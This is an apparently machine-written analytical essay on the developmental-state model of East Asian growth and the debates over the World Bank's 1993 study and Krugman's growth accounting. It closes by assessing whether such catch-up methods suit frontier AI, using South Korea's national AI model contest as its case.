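# The developmental state model: its critics and its limits as a guide to frontier AI

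## The developmental state and the World Bank's explanation of East Asian growth

A developmental state puts industrial growth first and steers private firms towards it through a capable bureaucracy. The idea comes from studies of postwar Japan, and scholars soon extended it to South Korea and Taiwan. Such a state works mainly through industrial policy, which is government action meant to change what an economy produces, usually by favouring chosen industries or activities. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993), the best-known attempt to explain the region's growth, reports that real income per person rose more than fourfold in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore between 1960 and 1985. Nobody disputes this growth, but economists have argued for over thirty years about how much industrial policy contributed to it. The argument matters for policy again because rich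 countries are supporting chosen industries such as chips and green energy, and some governments now want a domestic maker of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

### How a developmental state works

Four books shaped the model. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), described how Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) guided private companies. Johnson argued that the US government mostly set the rules of competition and left the result to firms, whereas Japanese officials decided which industries the country should have and then tried to get firms to build them. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) described a similar approach in South Korea, where the government made capital cheap for industries that would not have survived at market prices. Amsden called this "getting the prices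 wrong", and meant it as praise. Robert Wade covered Taiwan in *Governing the Market* (1990). The sociologist Peter Evans, in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), asked why similar tools led to corruption elsewhere. He argued that officials need enough independence to refuse a firm's request and close enough ties with firms to know what is happening in an industry.

These accounts describe four components, each relying on the one before. The first is a civil service that politicians and lobbyists cannot easily pressure. Governments recruited officials on merit, paid them well and kept legislators out of the details. For example, Birdsall (2025), who co-authored the Bank's study, recalls in the retrospective *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* that Indonesia's parliament could discuss only the broad lines of the budget.

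Officials then need something that firms want, and in East Asia this was mainly credit. Governments held interest rates on deposits and loans somewhat below the market level, a practice economists call financial repression. At those rates, firms wanted to borrow more than banks could lend, so the state rationed loans itself or told the banks how to. Savers, mostly households, paid for the cheap loans by earning less interest. Lane (2025) writes in *Manufacturing Revolutions* that during South Korea's heavy-industry drive of the 1970s, half of all domestic credit took the form of subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below those of benchmark loans.

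Subsidised credit encourages waste and favouritism, so governments expected results in return, usually measured by exports. They used exports because foreign customers would not buy a firm's products just because it had a ministry's favour or a protected home market. South Korea and Taiwan linked subsidised credit to a firm's export orders. Korean officials also tracked the exports and profits of each chaebol, a large family-controlled business group such as Samsung or LG.

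The remaining part, ending help for firms that fail, is the hardest for any government. The World Bank reports that South Korea drove some major enterprises into bankruptcy when they missed their targets, and that governments across the region revised or dropped many of their industrial upgrading programmes when results disappointed. But in the mid-1980s the Korean government bailed out struggling firms in heavy machinery, shipbuilding, shipping and overseas construction, and it "rationalised" 78 corporations between 1985 and 1988. Critics returned to this weakness after the financial crisis of 1997.

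### The World Bank's account

At the start of the 1990s, most economists at the World Bank assumed that free markets were the route to growth, a view that did not fit easily with Japan's record. The Japanese government, whose aid programme the Bank had criticised, offered to pay the extra costs of a study of East Asia's success. Birdsall, who then headed the Bank's policy research department, appointed the economist John Page to lead it. Page's team studied eight economies: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

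The team gave most of the credit to what it called fundamentals. These governments kept inflation at about 9 percent a year, half the average of other low- and middle-income economies. They encouraged saving, put public money into primary and secondary schools rather than universities, and welcomed foreign technology. The World Bank estimated that investment in physical capital and schooling explained roughly two-thirds of the growth. It attributed the rest to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Paul Krugman and others soon disputed how much TFP had contributed.

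Leaders who faced recent wars or communist movements at home also needed public support, and they won it by sharing the gains from growth with ordinary people. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land, Hong Kong and Singapore built huge amounts of public housing, and Malaysia set up programmes to raise the wealth of ethnic Malays. The team called this principle shared growth. It also had an economic purpose, since a family that has received land or schooling expects to earn from it for decades and has less reason to disrupt the economy.

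The World Bank conceded that fundamentals did not fully explain the region's growth. The intervention it favoured most was the export push, broad state support for firms that export manufactured goods. Governments gave exporters credit, tax incentives and duty-free imports of the parts and machines they needed, often while protecting the home market. Selling abroad put firms in touch with foreign buyers and equipment suppliers, from whom they learned better methods, and some of that knowledge spread to other domestic firms. Exporters earn nothing when their knowledge spreads this way, so without support they would do too little to acquire it.

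The World Bank team's most original idea was the contest, in which firms competed for state support and were judged by published rules and measured performance. Civil servants judged the contests, and the winners typically received credit or foreign exchange. In Japan and South Korea, firms helped write the rules in deliberation councils, where officials and business leaders exchanged information and settled policy for an industry. Because everyone on a council could see how the government would allocate its support, firms had less to gain from private lobbying. The team therefore criticised theories of the developmental state for overlooking cooperation between government and business. The criticism has some force against accounts that treat planners as all-powerful, but it hardly applies to Evans, because close ties with firms are half of his model.

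### The case against promoting specific industries

The World Bank was much harsher about the developmental state's central tool, the promotion of specific industries. It concluded that this "generally did not work" and held little promise for other developing economies. It found that directed credit had worked in some situations, but at high risk. The Bank clearly recommended only the export push.

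The evidence for this verdict rests on TFP. A country's manufacturing productivity depends on how productive each industry is and on how large each industry is. If *A* stands for TFP and *v* for an industry's share of manufacturing value added, the change from one period to the next is

ΔlogA = Σ vᵢ,ₜ log Aᵢ,ₜ − Σ vᵢ,ₜ₋₁ log Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁

where the sums run over all industries *i*. Promotion could therefore raise the total by enlarging industries with fast productivity growth. The team took metal products and machinery, a heavily promoted group that had grown unusually large, and asked what would have happened had it been only as big as in a typical country at the same income. It gave the surplus to other industries, left every industry's own productivity growth unchanged, and recalculated.

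| | Actual share of manufacturing | Share at the international norm | TFP growth a year, actual | TFP growth a year, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1966–85 | 38% | 14% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Japan, 1960–79 | 41% | 24% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

The differences looked small to the World Bank team, and productivity growth across Korean industries was not simply linked to government promotion. Productivity grew 3.7 percent a year in iron and steel, which planners favoured, and 10.7 percent in textiles. But it grew 11.2 percent in transport equipment, another heavy industry.

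An extra 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year, compounded over nineteen years, leaves South Korean manufacturing about 11 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been. Many governments would welcome a gain of that size, though it is not a miracle. A deeper problem is that the calculation holds each industry's productivity growth fixed. If cheap credit and protection helped Korean shipyards or machine makers learn faster, that benefit is counted on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The World Bank acknowledged that promotion might also have raised productivity in other industries, but thought large effects of that kind unlikely.

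The team separately tested whether the industries that grew were the ones a free market would have favoured. South Korea began with plenty of labour and little capital, so trade theory predicts growth in industries with low wages and low output per worker. Those were the industries that gained ground in 1973–80, the years of heaviest intervention, and in 1988 textiles and garments were still nearly three times as large as the international norm. But the fastest-growing industries also included machinery, electrical machinery and metals. The government was promoting all three, but because their output per worker happened to be slightly below average, the test counts their growth as the work of the market.

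Page's team acknowledged that it could prove little. Nobody can observe how South Korea would have grown without its industrial policy, and the team had chosen the eight economies because they had grown fast. It borrowed a phrase from Keynes and called its judgement an "essay in persuasion".

### What the critics attacked

Many economists were not persuaded. In a 1994 critique that Birdsall describes as long and stinging, Dani Rodrik criticized the definition of industrial policy. The Bank's team counted only efforts to change the mix of industries, which excluded the export push that had worked and left only the intervention that had supposedly failed. Rodrik also thought the book contradicted itself by describing intervention at length and then crediting the market.

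The Cambridge economist Ajit Singh (1995) took the same point further in *'Openness' and the 'Market Friendly' Approach to Development*, objecting that the Bank had assessed directed credit, export promotion and the promotion of industries separately, although governments had used them as a package. The Bank's own account supports his objection, since it reports that officials judged even their selective programmes by exports, so those programmes promoted exports indirectly. In ordinary usage, industrial policy includes favouring an activity such as exporting. Under that definition, the Bank's finding is much milder, namely that one kind of industrial policy worked well and the evidence for another kind was poor.

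TFP is also an odd measure of what the planners were trying to do. A MITI vice-minister quoted by Singh said that Japan had deliberately chosen industries that looked "most inappropriate" on current costs, such as steel, cars and computers, because world demand for them would grow and their technology would advance quickly. According to Singh, the ministry's immediate worry was the balance of payments, because Japan could grow only as fast as its exports could pay for its imports. A policy can ease that constraint even if TFP grows no faster in the promoted industry than in textiles. Wade similarly argued that a fair assessment would examine whether particular interventions achieved their purpose. One of Wade's examples was Taiwanese officials nudging foreign firms to buy parts from local suppliers instead of importing them.

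Rodrik also argued that initial conditions mattered. By 1960 South Korea and Taiwan already had good schooling for their income and a fairly equal distribution of land, and a country with those advantages might have grown fast under many different policies. This argument reduces the credit due to both the planners and the fundamentals the Bank emphasized. In *The East Asian Miracle*, a paper restating the team's case, Page (1994) labelled the argument's supporters "predestinarians" and set their view aside because, if true, it would leave few lessons for policy. That implication would be unwelcome, but it isn't evidence against the argument. Birdsall now accepts that the study largely overlooked initial conditions, but doubts that they are enough to explain the growth that followed.

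In a 1994 review, Amsden argued that even if other countries lacked Korea's institutions, the Bank could have asked how they might build them or adjust the model to work without them. Amsden's greatest disappointment was the "failure to study seriously how elements of the East Asian model can be adapted". According to Birdsall, there is still no such study three decades later.

In 1996 Wade explained these gaps by calling the study an exercise in "paradigm maintenance". In his account, Japan wanted recognition for its own approach to development, the Bank wanted to keep giving the same advice, and both could find sentences to quote in a text that left the Bank's position unchanged. Birdsall, who had to defend the draft inside the Bank, gives details consistent with this account. The vice-president for East Asia objected to the word "strategic" in the proposed subtitle, and it was removed.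 Staff in that department were trying to talk Indonesia out of building its own aircraft industry, and they feared any sentence that might help the industry's supporters. The people judging the evidence had a policy to protect, which matters where the study's conclusions rest more on judgement than on proof. This does not make the conclusions false, and the Indonesian aircraft venture did fail.

### Newer evidence from South Korea

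Lane returned to the episode that the Bank had treated as its main example of failure, South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973–79. The drive had military origins: in 1969 President Nixon declared that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea, which had a hostile neighbour and no arms industry, wanted the materials to build one. Foreign lenders doubted that it would succeed. In 1969 the World Bank helped to block an early steel mill, arguing that the country had no comparative advantage in steel. President Park Chung-hee continued despite this, and in January 1973 the government announced the drive, which covered steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

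Lane uses a difference-in-differences comparison, which follows targeted and untargeted manufacturing industries year by year from 1967 to 1986 and measures how the gap between them changed after 1973. Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100 percent more than in the others, and labour productivity ended up more than 15 percent higher. The targeted industries became 10 percentage points more likely to reach a comparative advantage in world markets. Industries that bought their products, such as users of steel, also expanded. The gains outlasted the drive, and some appeared only after it had ended. Lane found no sign that the drive had deprived other industries of investment.

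Officials may have picked industries that were about to boom anyway. The military motive makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since the planners also studied Japan's path to see which industries lay within reach. As a check, Lane compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad. No such check can show whether the economy as a whole gained more than it spent on cheap loans and, later, on bailouts, because the method only measures how the targeted industries did relative to others in the same country.

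Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the Bank's claim that promotion barely changed the structure of Korean industry. The two differ partly because the Bank compared South Korea with an international norm, while Lane compared it with its own path before 1973, which is a more direct way to judge what the policy did. Hindsight does not explain the difference, because Lane's data stop in 1986 and the Bank's figures on Korean industry run to 1988.

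Other recent work supports the Bank on a different point, the quality of officials. *Personnel is policy (implementation)* (Barteska and Lee, 2025) studies the managers of South Korea's export promotion offices in 87 countries between 1965 and 2000. An earlier version, *Bureaucrats and the Korean Export Miracle* (Barteska and Lee, 2024), explains that the government moved these managers to a new country every three years, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the manager from the effect of the country. An office raised exports to its host country by 38 percent on average. A manager one standard deviation more able than the average added another 37 percent, while under a manager one standard deviation less able, nearly all of the average gain disappeared.

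The better managers seem to have succeeded by passing on information, because under them Korean exports responded more strongly when a host country's demand for imports rose. The agency also learned which managers were good, and those who did well in a first posting were more likely to get another. These offices helped firms find customers, which is a simpler job than deciding which company should build a steel mill. Ability probably matters at least as much in the harder job.

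Birdsall concedes that the 1993 study was too attached to the free-market thinking of its time, but says its caution towards countries with weak institutions was "not far off". She argues that industrial policy makes sense only where public finances are stable and firms cannot easily buy favours from officials, and measures of governance have improved little worldwide since 1993. She is defending a study she helped write, although her part in it concerned education, inequality and labour. Her case does not depend on the Bank's productivity test. A government can accept Lane's result and still doubt that it has the officials to repeat it. Birdsall thinks that some developing countries now have such officials and could try. For many of the others, her priorities are good schools, a well-paid civil service and regular consultation between officials and business.

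## Krugman's argument that the growth came from inputs

The World Bank credited rising total factor productivity (TFP) with about a third of East Asia's growth. In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, the economist Paul Krugman (1994) argued that efficiency had grown far less than this implied. He wrote mainly about Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, often called the four tigers. In his view they had grown by employing more people, educating them for longer and building more factories and machines. Such growth has to slow down, and it does not show that planners made the economy more efficient.

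### How growth accounting works

Krugman relied on growth accounting, which splits output growth into the parts due to capital, labour and TFP. The basic equation is

*a* = *y* − *s* × *k* − (1 − *s*) × *l*

where *a* is TFP growth, *y* is output growth, *k* is growth in the stock of machines and buildings, and *l* is growth in labour. The weight *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and workers receive the rest. Economists use income shares as weights because in a competitive market each input earns roughly what it adds to output. If capital receives 40 percent of income, a 1 percent increase in capital should raise output by 0.4 percent. Nobody observes TFP growth directly. It is whatever remains after the subtraction, so it includes better technology and management but also every error in the other figures.

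Krugman used an invented country to explain why growth from capital alone fades. Each worker there starts with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 of goods a year, and capital earns a 40 percent return. The country invests 20 percent of its output, which gives each worker another $2,000 of equipment and raises output by $800, or 8 percent. By the time equipment per worker has doubled to $20,000, output per worker has reached only $14,000. The return on new equipment has also fallen, because each additional machine adds less than the one before. Investing 20 percent of output now buys $2,800 of equipment per worker. At a 30 percent return this adds $840 to output, or 6 percent, and at 25 percent it adds $700, or 5 percent. Growth keeps falling unless TFP rises.

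### From the Soviet Union to Singapore

Krugman's historical example was the Soviet Union, whose growth in the 1950s alarmed Western observers. Economists who traced the sources of that growth found that Soviet planners had moved millions of people from farms to cities, brought women into paid work, expanded schooling and put a growing share of industrial output into new factories. These inputs explained almost all of the growth. Efficiency was rising more slowly than in the West, or not at all, and some economists predicted a slowdown long before it became obvious.

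Singapore was the closest parallel. Its economy grew by 8.5 percent a year between 1966 and 1990, while the employed share of the population rose from 27 to 51 percent and investment rose from 11 to over 40 percent of output. More than half of its workers had no formal education in 1966, and by 1990 two-thirds had completed secondary school. Singapore could not repeat these changes, because the employed share could not double again and investing 70 percent of output would leave little to live on. Krugman therefore expected its growth to slow. He thought East Asia as a whole would keep growing faster than the West, but not at its recent pace.

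Krugman argued that if industrial policy had worked, it should have produced unusually fast growth in efficiency, and he saw no sign of that. In his view, the tigers had simply saved and invested a great deal, and had grown as ordinary economic theory predicts.

Krugman exempted Japan, which combined rapid investment with rapid gains in efficiency in the 1950s and 1960s. This exception is important to the debate about the developmental state because scholars first based the model on Japan.

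### The evidence he used

Krugman took his figures from the economists Alwyn Young, Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau. Young's final results appeared a year later, when Young (1995), in *The tyranny of numbers*, documented how quickly the employed share of the population, schooling and, except in Hong Kong, the investment share of output had risen in the four economies. Felipe and McCombie (2023), in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*, a critical survey, summarise his decomposition:

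| | Output growth (% a year) | Points from capital | Points from labour | Points from TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out agriculture. In Singapore, capital grew by 11.5 percent a year and received about 49 percent of income, so it accounts for 5.6 percentage points of annual growth. Labour accounts for another 2.9 points, which leaves almost nothing for TFP.

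Young's conclusion was milder than Krugman's. The working paper that Krugman cited, *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994), compares the tigers with other countries over periods of two decades or more. TFP grew by 1.4 percent a year in the United States, 2.0 percent in Brazil, 3.0 percent in France and 4.1 percent in Japan. By comparison, TFP growth in the tigers other than Singapore was ordinary. Krugman found "startlingly little evidence" of better efficiency across the region, which is a fair description of Singapore but not of Taiwan.

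Kim and Lau reached a harsher result. They estimated the relation between inputs and output from data on the tigers and five rich countries, instead of assuming that income shares were the right weights. They could not reject the hypothesis that the tigers had made no technical progress. This does not prove that there was none, and both men later published more favourable findings. Hahn and Kim (2000), in *Sources of East Asian Growth*, judged the region's TFP growth moderate compared with that of rich countries but high compared with that of other developing regions. Park and Lau (2015), in *Productivity Lessons for the Asian Region*, let the rate of technical progress change in 1985 and attributed 42 percent of the tigers' growth in the 1980s to technical progress. However, their estimates are imprecise, and after 1985 only Taiwan's rate differs from zero at the usual level of statistical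 confidence.

### Disputes over the numbers

The World Bank's higher estimates of TFP growth are a weak reply to Krugman because they depend on a low weight for capital. The World Bank team compared 87 economies to estimate how much output rises with capital, and got a weight of only 0.18, partly because 13 developing countries had added capital per worker while their output per worker fell. With that weight, TFP grew by 3.1 percent a year in South Korea and 1.2 percent in Singapore. When the team used only rich countries, the weight rose to 0.40, and the two estimates dropped to 0.2 and −3.0 percent. In Young's working paper, capital's actual share of income ranges from 0.29 in Taiwan to 0.53 in Singapore, so 0.18 looks much too low for the tigers.

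Other assumptions matter almost as much. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, estimated that the tigers' TFP grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year in 1975–90, using a capital share of one third. When he raised the share to 0.45 and moved the period to 1970–85, the estimate fell to 1.0 percent. Sarel's equation also has no term for schooling, which according to Young added about 1 percent a year to labour input. Some of what Young counts as labour therefore appears as productivity in Sarel's figures.

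Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, tried to avoid the capital stock, which statisticians have to piece together from decades of investment records. He looked at what workers and capital earned. If an economy gets more output from the same inputs, somebody must receive the extra income, so wages or returns on capital have to rise. TFP growth should then equal

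*a* = (1 − *s*) × *w* + *s* × *r*

where *w* is growth in wages and *r* is growth in the return on capital. For Singapore this gave between 1.5 and 2.2 percent a year, depending on how he measured the return, whereas the usual method gave slightly less than zero. Young's data implied that the return on capital in Singapore had fallen from 37 percent in the mid-1960s to 13 percent in the mid-1980s. Hsieh found no such collapse in lending rates or in the return on shares, and he concluded that the national accounts overstated investment. Young replied that Hsieh had ignored changes in tax, but Hsieh's own check suggested that taxes could not explain the gap.

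In 2011 Fernald and Neiman partly reconciled the two by showing that capital subsidies, unequal taxes and pure profits were important in Singapore. A firm with subsidised capital or a protected market can earn a return quite different from the market interest rate. Singapore's record therefore remains uncertain. Hsieh's estimate for Taiwan was about a percentage point higher than Young's, but his estimate for South Korea was about the same. South Korea is the more important case for the argument over industrial policy.

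### Learning, investment and technical progress

Nelson and Pack (1998), in *The Asian miracle and modern growth theory*, objected to the idea that development follows once a country has made the investments. They distinguished theories of accumulation from theories of assimilation, in which firms must also learn to use technology that is new to them. Felipe and McCombie quote an earlier study's account of Hyundai's attempt to build its own car engine, which shows how hard this learning can be. The company had bought foreign equipment, hired consultants and signed licences, but its engineers still needed fourteen months to produce a prototype, and the engine block broke at the first test. They went through 2,888 design changes and 97 test engines before the design was good enough.

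Nelson and Pack also found a problem with using income shares as weights. Capital per worker rose quickly in all four economies. If firms cannot easily replace workers with machines, this should make machines less valuable and reduce capital's share of income, but the shares hardly changed. Nelson and Pack thought that labour-saving technology had kept the machines valuable. If so, technical progress kept capital's measured share from falling, and the usual equation attributes to capital some growth that belongs to TFP.

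Felipe and McCombie calculated how much this could matter over thirty years, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is as low as 0.2, TFP growth rises to 3.6 percent a year in South Korea and 2.6 percent in Singapore. At 0.8, the figures are only 2.0 and 0.4 percent. The same correction also raises TFP growth in rich countries, so it does not make the tigers look exceptional.

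A more basic difficulty is that investment may itself depend on technical progress. In Krugman's hypothetical country, capital starts with 40 percent of income. If it keeps that share and TFP grows by 3 percent a year, output and capital per worker can both grow by 5 percent a year indefinitely, with a constant return on capital. Growth accounting attributes 2 of those 5 points to capital. But without TFP growth, the return on new machines would fall, firms would have less reason to buy them, and those 2 points would fade too.

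Dividing the TFP growth in Young's table by labour's share of income gives the growth in output per worker that TFP could support if capital kept pace with output. By this measure, after adjusting for schooling, TFP accounts for about 90 percent of the growth in output per worker in Hong Kong, nearly 80 percent in Taiwan and about 60 percent in South Korea, but only about 13 percent in Singapore. The calculation favours technology, because it assumes that capital kept pace with output only because of TFP growth. Even so, it suggests that Krugman's description fits Singapore much better than the other three.

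### Whether TFP measures anything

Felipe and McCombie doubt that any of these calculations measure technical progress. Output always equals wages plus profits, because that is how national accountants define it. Hsieh's equation and the ordinary measure of TFP growth both follow from this definition alone, whatever the state of technology or competition. To interpret the result as technical progress, an economist must assume that the economy behaves like a single firm with a stable relation between inputs and output. Theorists have known since the 1960s that this assumption holds only under conditions that real economies do not meet.

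The objection is strong, but the numbers are still useful. If wages rise while the return on capital holds steady, people are getting more income from each unit of input, though we can't learn why from the arithmetic. Young (1992), in *A Tale of Two Cities*, compared Hong Kong, which left industry mostly to the market, with Singapore, whose government kept pushing firms into more advanced industries. He blamed this policy for Singapore's poor productivity, arguing that firms had moved on before they had the necessary skills. Joseph Stiglitz, whom Felipe and McCombie quote, replied that Hong Kong might have done better because it was the trading port for mainland China. The TFP figures fit both explanations.

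### Krugman's forecasts

Singapore's growth did slow, from 8.5 percent a year in the period Krugman studied to an average of roughly 6 percent from 1995 to 2010, according to official figures. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, nevertheless considered Krugman's prediction of slower growth refuted, because growth continued until 1997 and Singapore's income per person overtook that of the United States. But slower growth is compatible with a high income. Many people thought the financial crisis of 1997 proved Krugman right, though he said it had other causes.

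The slowdown is weak evidence that inputs had driven the earlier growth. Japan also slowed sharply after 1973, even though Krugman believed that its efficiency had grown fast. Any country that adopts foreign technology has less left to adopt as it gets richer. The Soviet parallel also failed in an important respect, because the tigers did not stagnate. Park and Lau find that TFP contributed much more to the tigers' growth after 2000, even as that growth slowed.

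Krugman's forecast for China's growth was too low. He warned that the country's statistics were poor and thought growth of 7 percent a year more realistic than 10 percent. Official figures put the average for 1995–2010 at about 10 percent. He also calculated that by 2010 China's economy would be 82 percent as large as America's if it grew at 7 percent a year, and a third larger than America's at 10 percent. These projections are a poor test of his forecast because they started from a World Bank estimate of China's size that later proved too high. Park and Lau's growth accounts show strong TFP growth in China from the 1980s onwards. Krugman had guessed that part of this was a one-time recovery from the disorder of Mao's last years, and he seems to have underestimated how much of it would last.

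### What follows for industrial policy

Krugman's inference about industrial policy is weaker than his account of Singapore. He looked for the effects of policy only in efficiency, but East Asian governments also used cheap credit to raise investment and, as the World Bank team noted, took on some of private investors' risk. If those measures worked, growth accounting would attribute the resulting growth to capital. Economy-wide TFP is also too broad to show what happened in a few promoted industries, where Lane later found lasting gains. Krugman's figures do count against the stronger claim that planners had found a way to make entire economies unusually efficient.

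His distinction between mobilising inputs and innovating survives the criticism. A government that controls credit can build steel mills quickly, and a rich one can buy computing power, an input to AI progress, but neither shows that it can develop technology that nobody has yet. Hyundai's engineers did far more than spend money, but they were learning to make something that foreign firms already made. Crafts (1999), in *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis*, expected the developmental state to become less attractive as these economies matured. A mature economy has already made most of the one-time gains from investment and schooling, and its firms have fewer foreign designs left to learn from.

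## Whether catch-up methods work in frontier AI

*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) formalizes the argument Crafts made about mature economies. In its growth model, firms can raise productivity either by adopting technology that exists elsewhere, which is catch-up, or by innovating. Policies that help firms copy and invest can serve a country well when it is far behind and has a lot to adopt, but they can hold it back near the frontier, where there is little left to copy. AI makes the problem harder, because a country that wants its own frontier model must catch up with a technology that changes within months.

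### The distance-to-frontier model

Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, reduce the model to one equation:

*g* = *μₙ* × (*γ* − 1) + *μₘ* × (1/*a* − 1)

Here *g* is a year's productivity growth and *a* is the country's productivity as a fraction of the frontier's. Each year a fraction *μₙ* of industries innovates, which multiplies their productivity by *γ*. Another fraction, *μₘ*, copies the frontier and reaches its productivity level. As *a* approaches 1, imitation adds less to growth because the gap to the frontier is smaller.

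Suppose that 10 percent of industries innovate each year and become 10 percent more productive, while 2 percent copy the frontier:

| Productivity relative to the frontier | Points from imitation | Points from innovation | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

How far this country catches up also depends on how fast the frontier advances. If the frontier advances by 2 percent a year, the country closes the gap only until its own growth has slowed to 2 percent, which happens at two-thirds of frontier productivity. If the frontier advances by 5 percent a year, the country settles at one-third. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, get the same result from a fuller model, in which followers end up growing as fast as the frontier but a faster frontier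 leaves them further behind. To stay at 95 percent of a frontier that grows by 5 percent a year, the country in the example would have to copy the frontier in 76 percent of its industries every year, instead of 2 percent.

The 2006 paper also explains why policy has to change as a country catches up. Established firms can do most of the copying if they invest enough, so subsidies and limits on competition may help at first. Innovation depends more on finding the most capable firms and managers, which favours younger firms and shorter business relationships. A country can get stuck with the earlier policies. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002), the working-paper version, adds that firms which profit from those policies may bribe politicians to keep them.

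The evidence comes from more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Being relatively closed to trade did not seem to hurt growth in countries far below the frontier, but it hurt more as countries got closer to the frontier. The pattern was similar for countries where starting a company took a long time. These are correlations across whole economies, and neither variable measures industrial policy directly, so the results support the general idea but don't establish how it applies to one industry.

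### Which conditions of catch-up still hold

State-led catch-up worked best where firms had a known, slow-moving target, could acquire the technology, depended on the state for capital and faced an objective test of performance. AI in late 2026 only partly meets these conditions.

Anyone can try the leading models, so latecomers can see what they have to match, but that target changes quickly. In 1973 South Korean planners could study Japan's path and expect a modern steel mill to stay useful for decades. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that in August 2026 the country's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, spoke of AI trends that change every three to six months.

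Followers can acquire a good deal of the technology. Researchers still publish much of the basic science, and firms can start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But the leading labs disclose little about how they choose data and train their newest models, and they don't license these methods the way foreign engine makers licensed designs to Hyundai. A firm that downloads a model doesn't learn how to make the next one. The downloaded model is enough for many uses, but it won't take a country past the best open-weight model.

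The developmental state model fits frontier AI worst on capital. In the 1970s the South Korean state controlled much of the country's credit. The capital that matters most in AI is computing power, and over 90 percent of it is in the United States and China, according to *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026). South Korea's largest commitment to a single AI model is 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, planned for 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about fifteen times as much capital spending in 2024, about $52 billion, mostly on servers and data centres. Some of that money pays for search and cloud services, so the gap in spending on models is smaller than these figures suggest, but there is still a gap.

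The South Korean state also can't ration chips that its biggest companies buy for themselves. Nvidia, the main supplier, has pledged to supply South Korea with 260,000 advanced GPUs, the processors used to train AI, by 2030. Draudt-Véjares and Lee report that these GPUs will go to Samsung, Hyundai, SK and Naver, while the state's project is to get 10,000. The government has more influence over start-ups, which can't afford such orders, and over electricity. But more than half of the public utility's planned grid projects are behind schedule, largely because permits take so long.

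### Whether more chips would be enough

Larger inputs have been a main source of better AI models, as Frey (2025) acknowledges in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, even though he distrusts scale as a strategy. A state that did secure enough chips and power would therefore have something frontier development requires, and would not simply repeat the Soviet experience that Krugman described.

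Any given training method still has diminishing returns, with each further gain taking a larger increase in computing power than the last. The leading labs get around this by improving their methods as they grow, using part of their computing power for the experiments that produce those improvements. A follower that buys the chips without doing comparable research will probably end up with an expensive version of an older model. So Krugman's limit applies in a weaker form. Competing at the frontier requires mobilising inputs, but the advantage goes to whoever uses them best.

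### South Korea's national AI model programme

South Korea has tried to organise both the inputs and the research. In mid-2025 its government launched a contest to develop a national AI model. It started with five teams and planned to eliminate them in rounds until two remained. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Teams had to design their models in South Korea and train them from scratch. The government supplied GPUs, and the two finalists were to have 1,000 each throughout 2027.

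The best-known contestant, Naver, lost its place under the training rule in January 2026 because its model contained a vision encoder from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver, an internet company, had presented its first large language model in 2021. NC AI, another of the original five, was also eliminated in that round.

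The rule used to remove Naver made sense if the aim was independence from foreign suppliers. It was an odd rule for catching up, because followers usually rely on foreign parts until they can replace them. Its security benefit is also limited. An encoder that a Korean company has already downloaded might have hidden flaws, but Alibaba can't switch it off.

The government then changed its rules to admit an extra team, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place. In August Motif's model came first among the four remaining teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of abilities such as coding, scientific reasoning and the use of long documents. It scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* that all four scores come from version 4.1.1 of the index. They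 can be compared with one another, but not with scores from versions that use other tests. The science ministry said Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

Five days after those scores appeared, the ministry eliminated Motif. Its scoring system allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessments and 25 to user evaluations (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The index supplied only 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about 4, which is what a proportional conversion produces, since 16 percent of 25 is 4. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart across all benchmarks, 2.4 apart on expert assessments and 5 apart on user evaluations, so the expert and user scores could together outweigh any benchmark lead.

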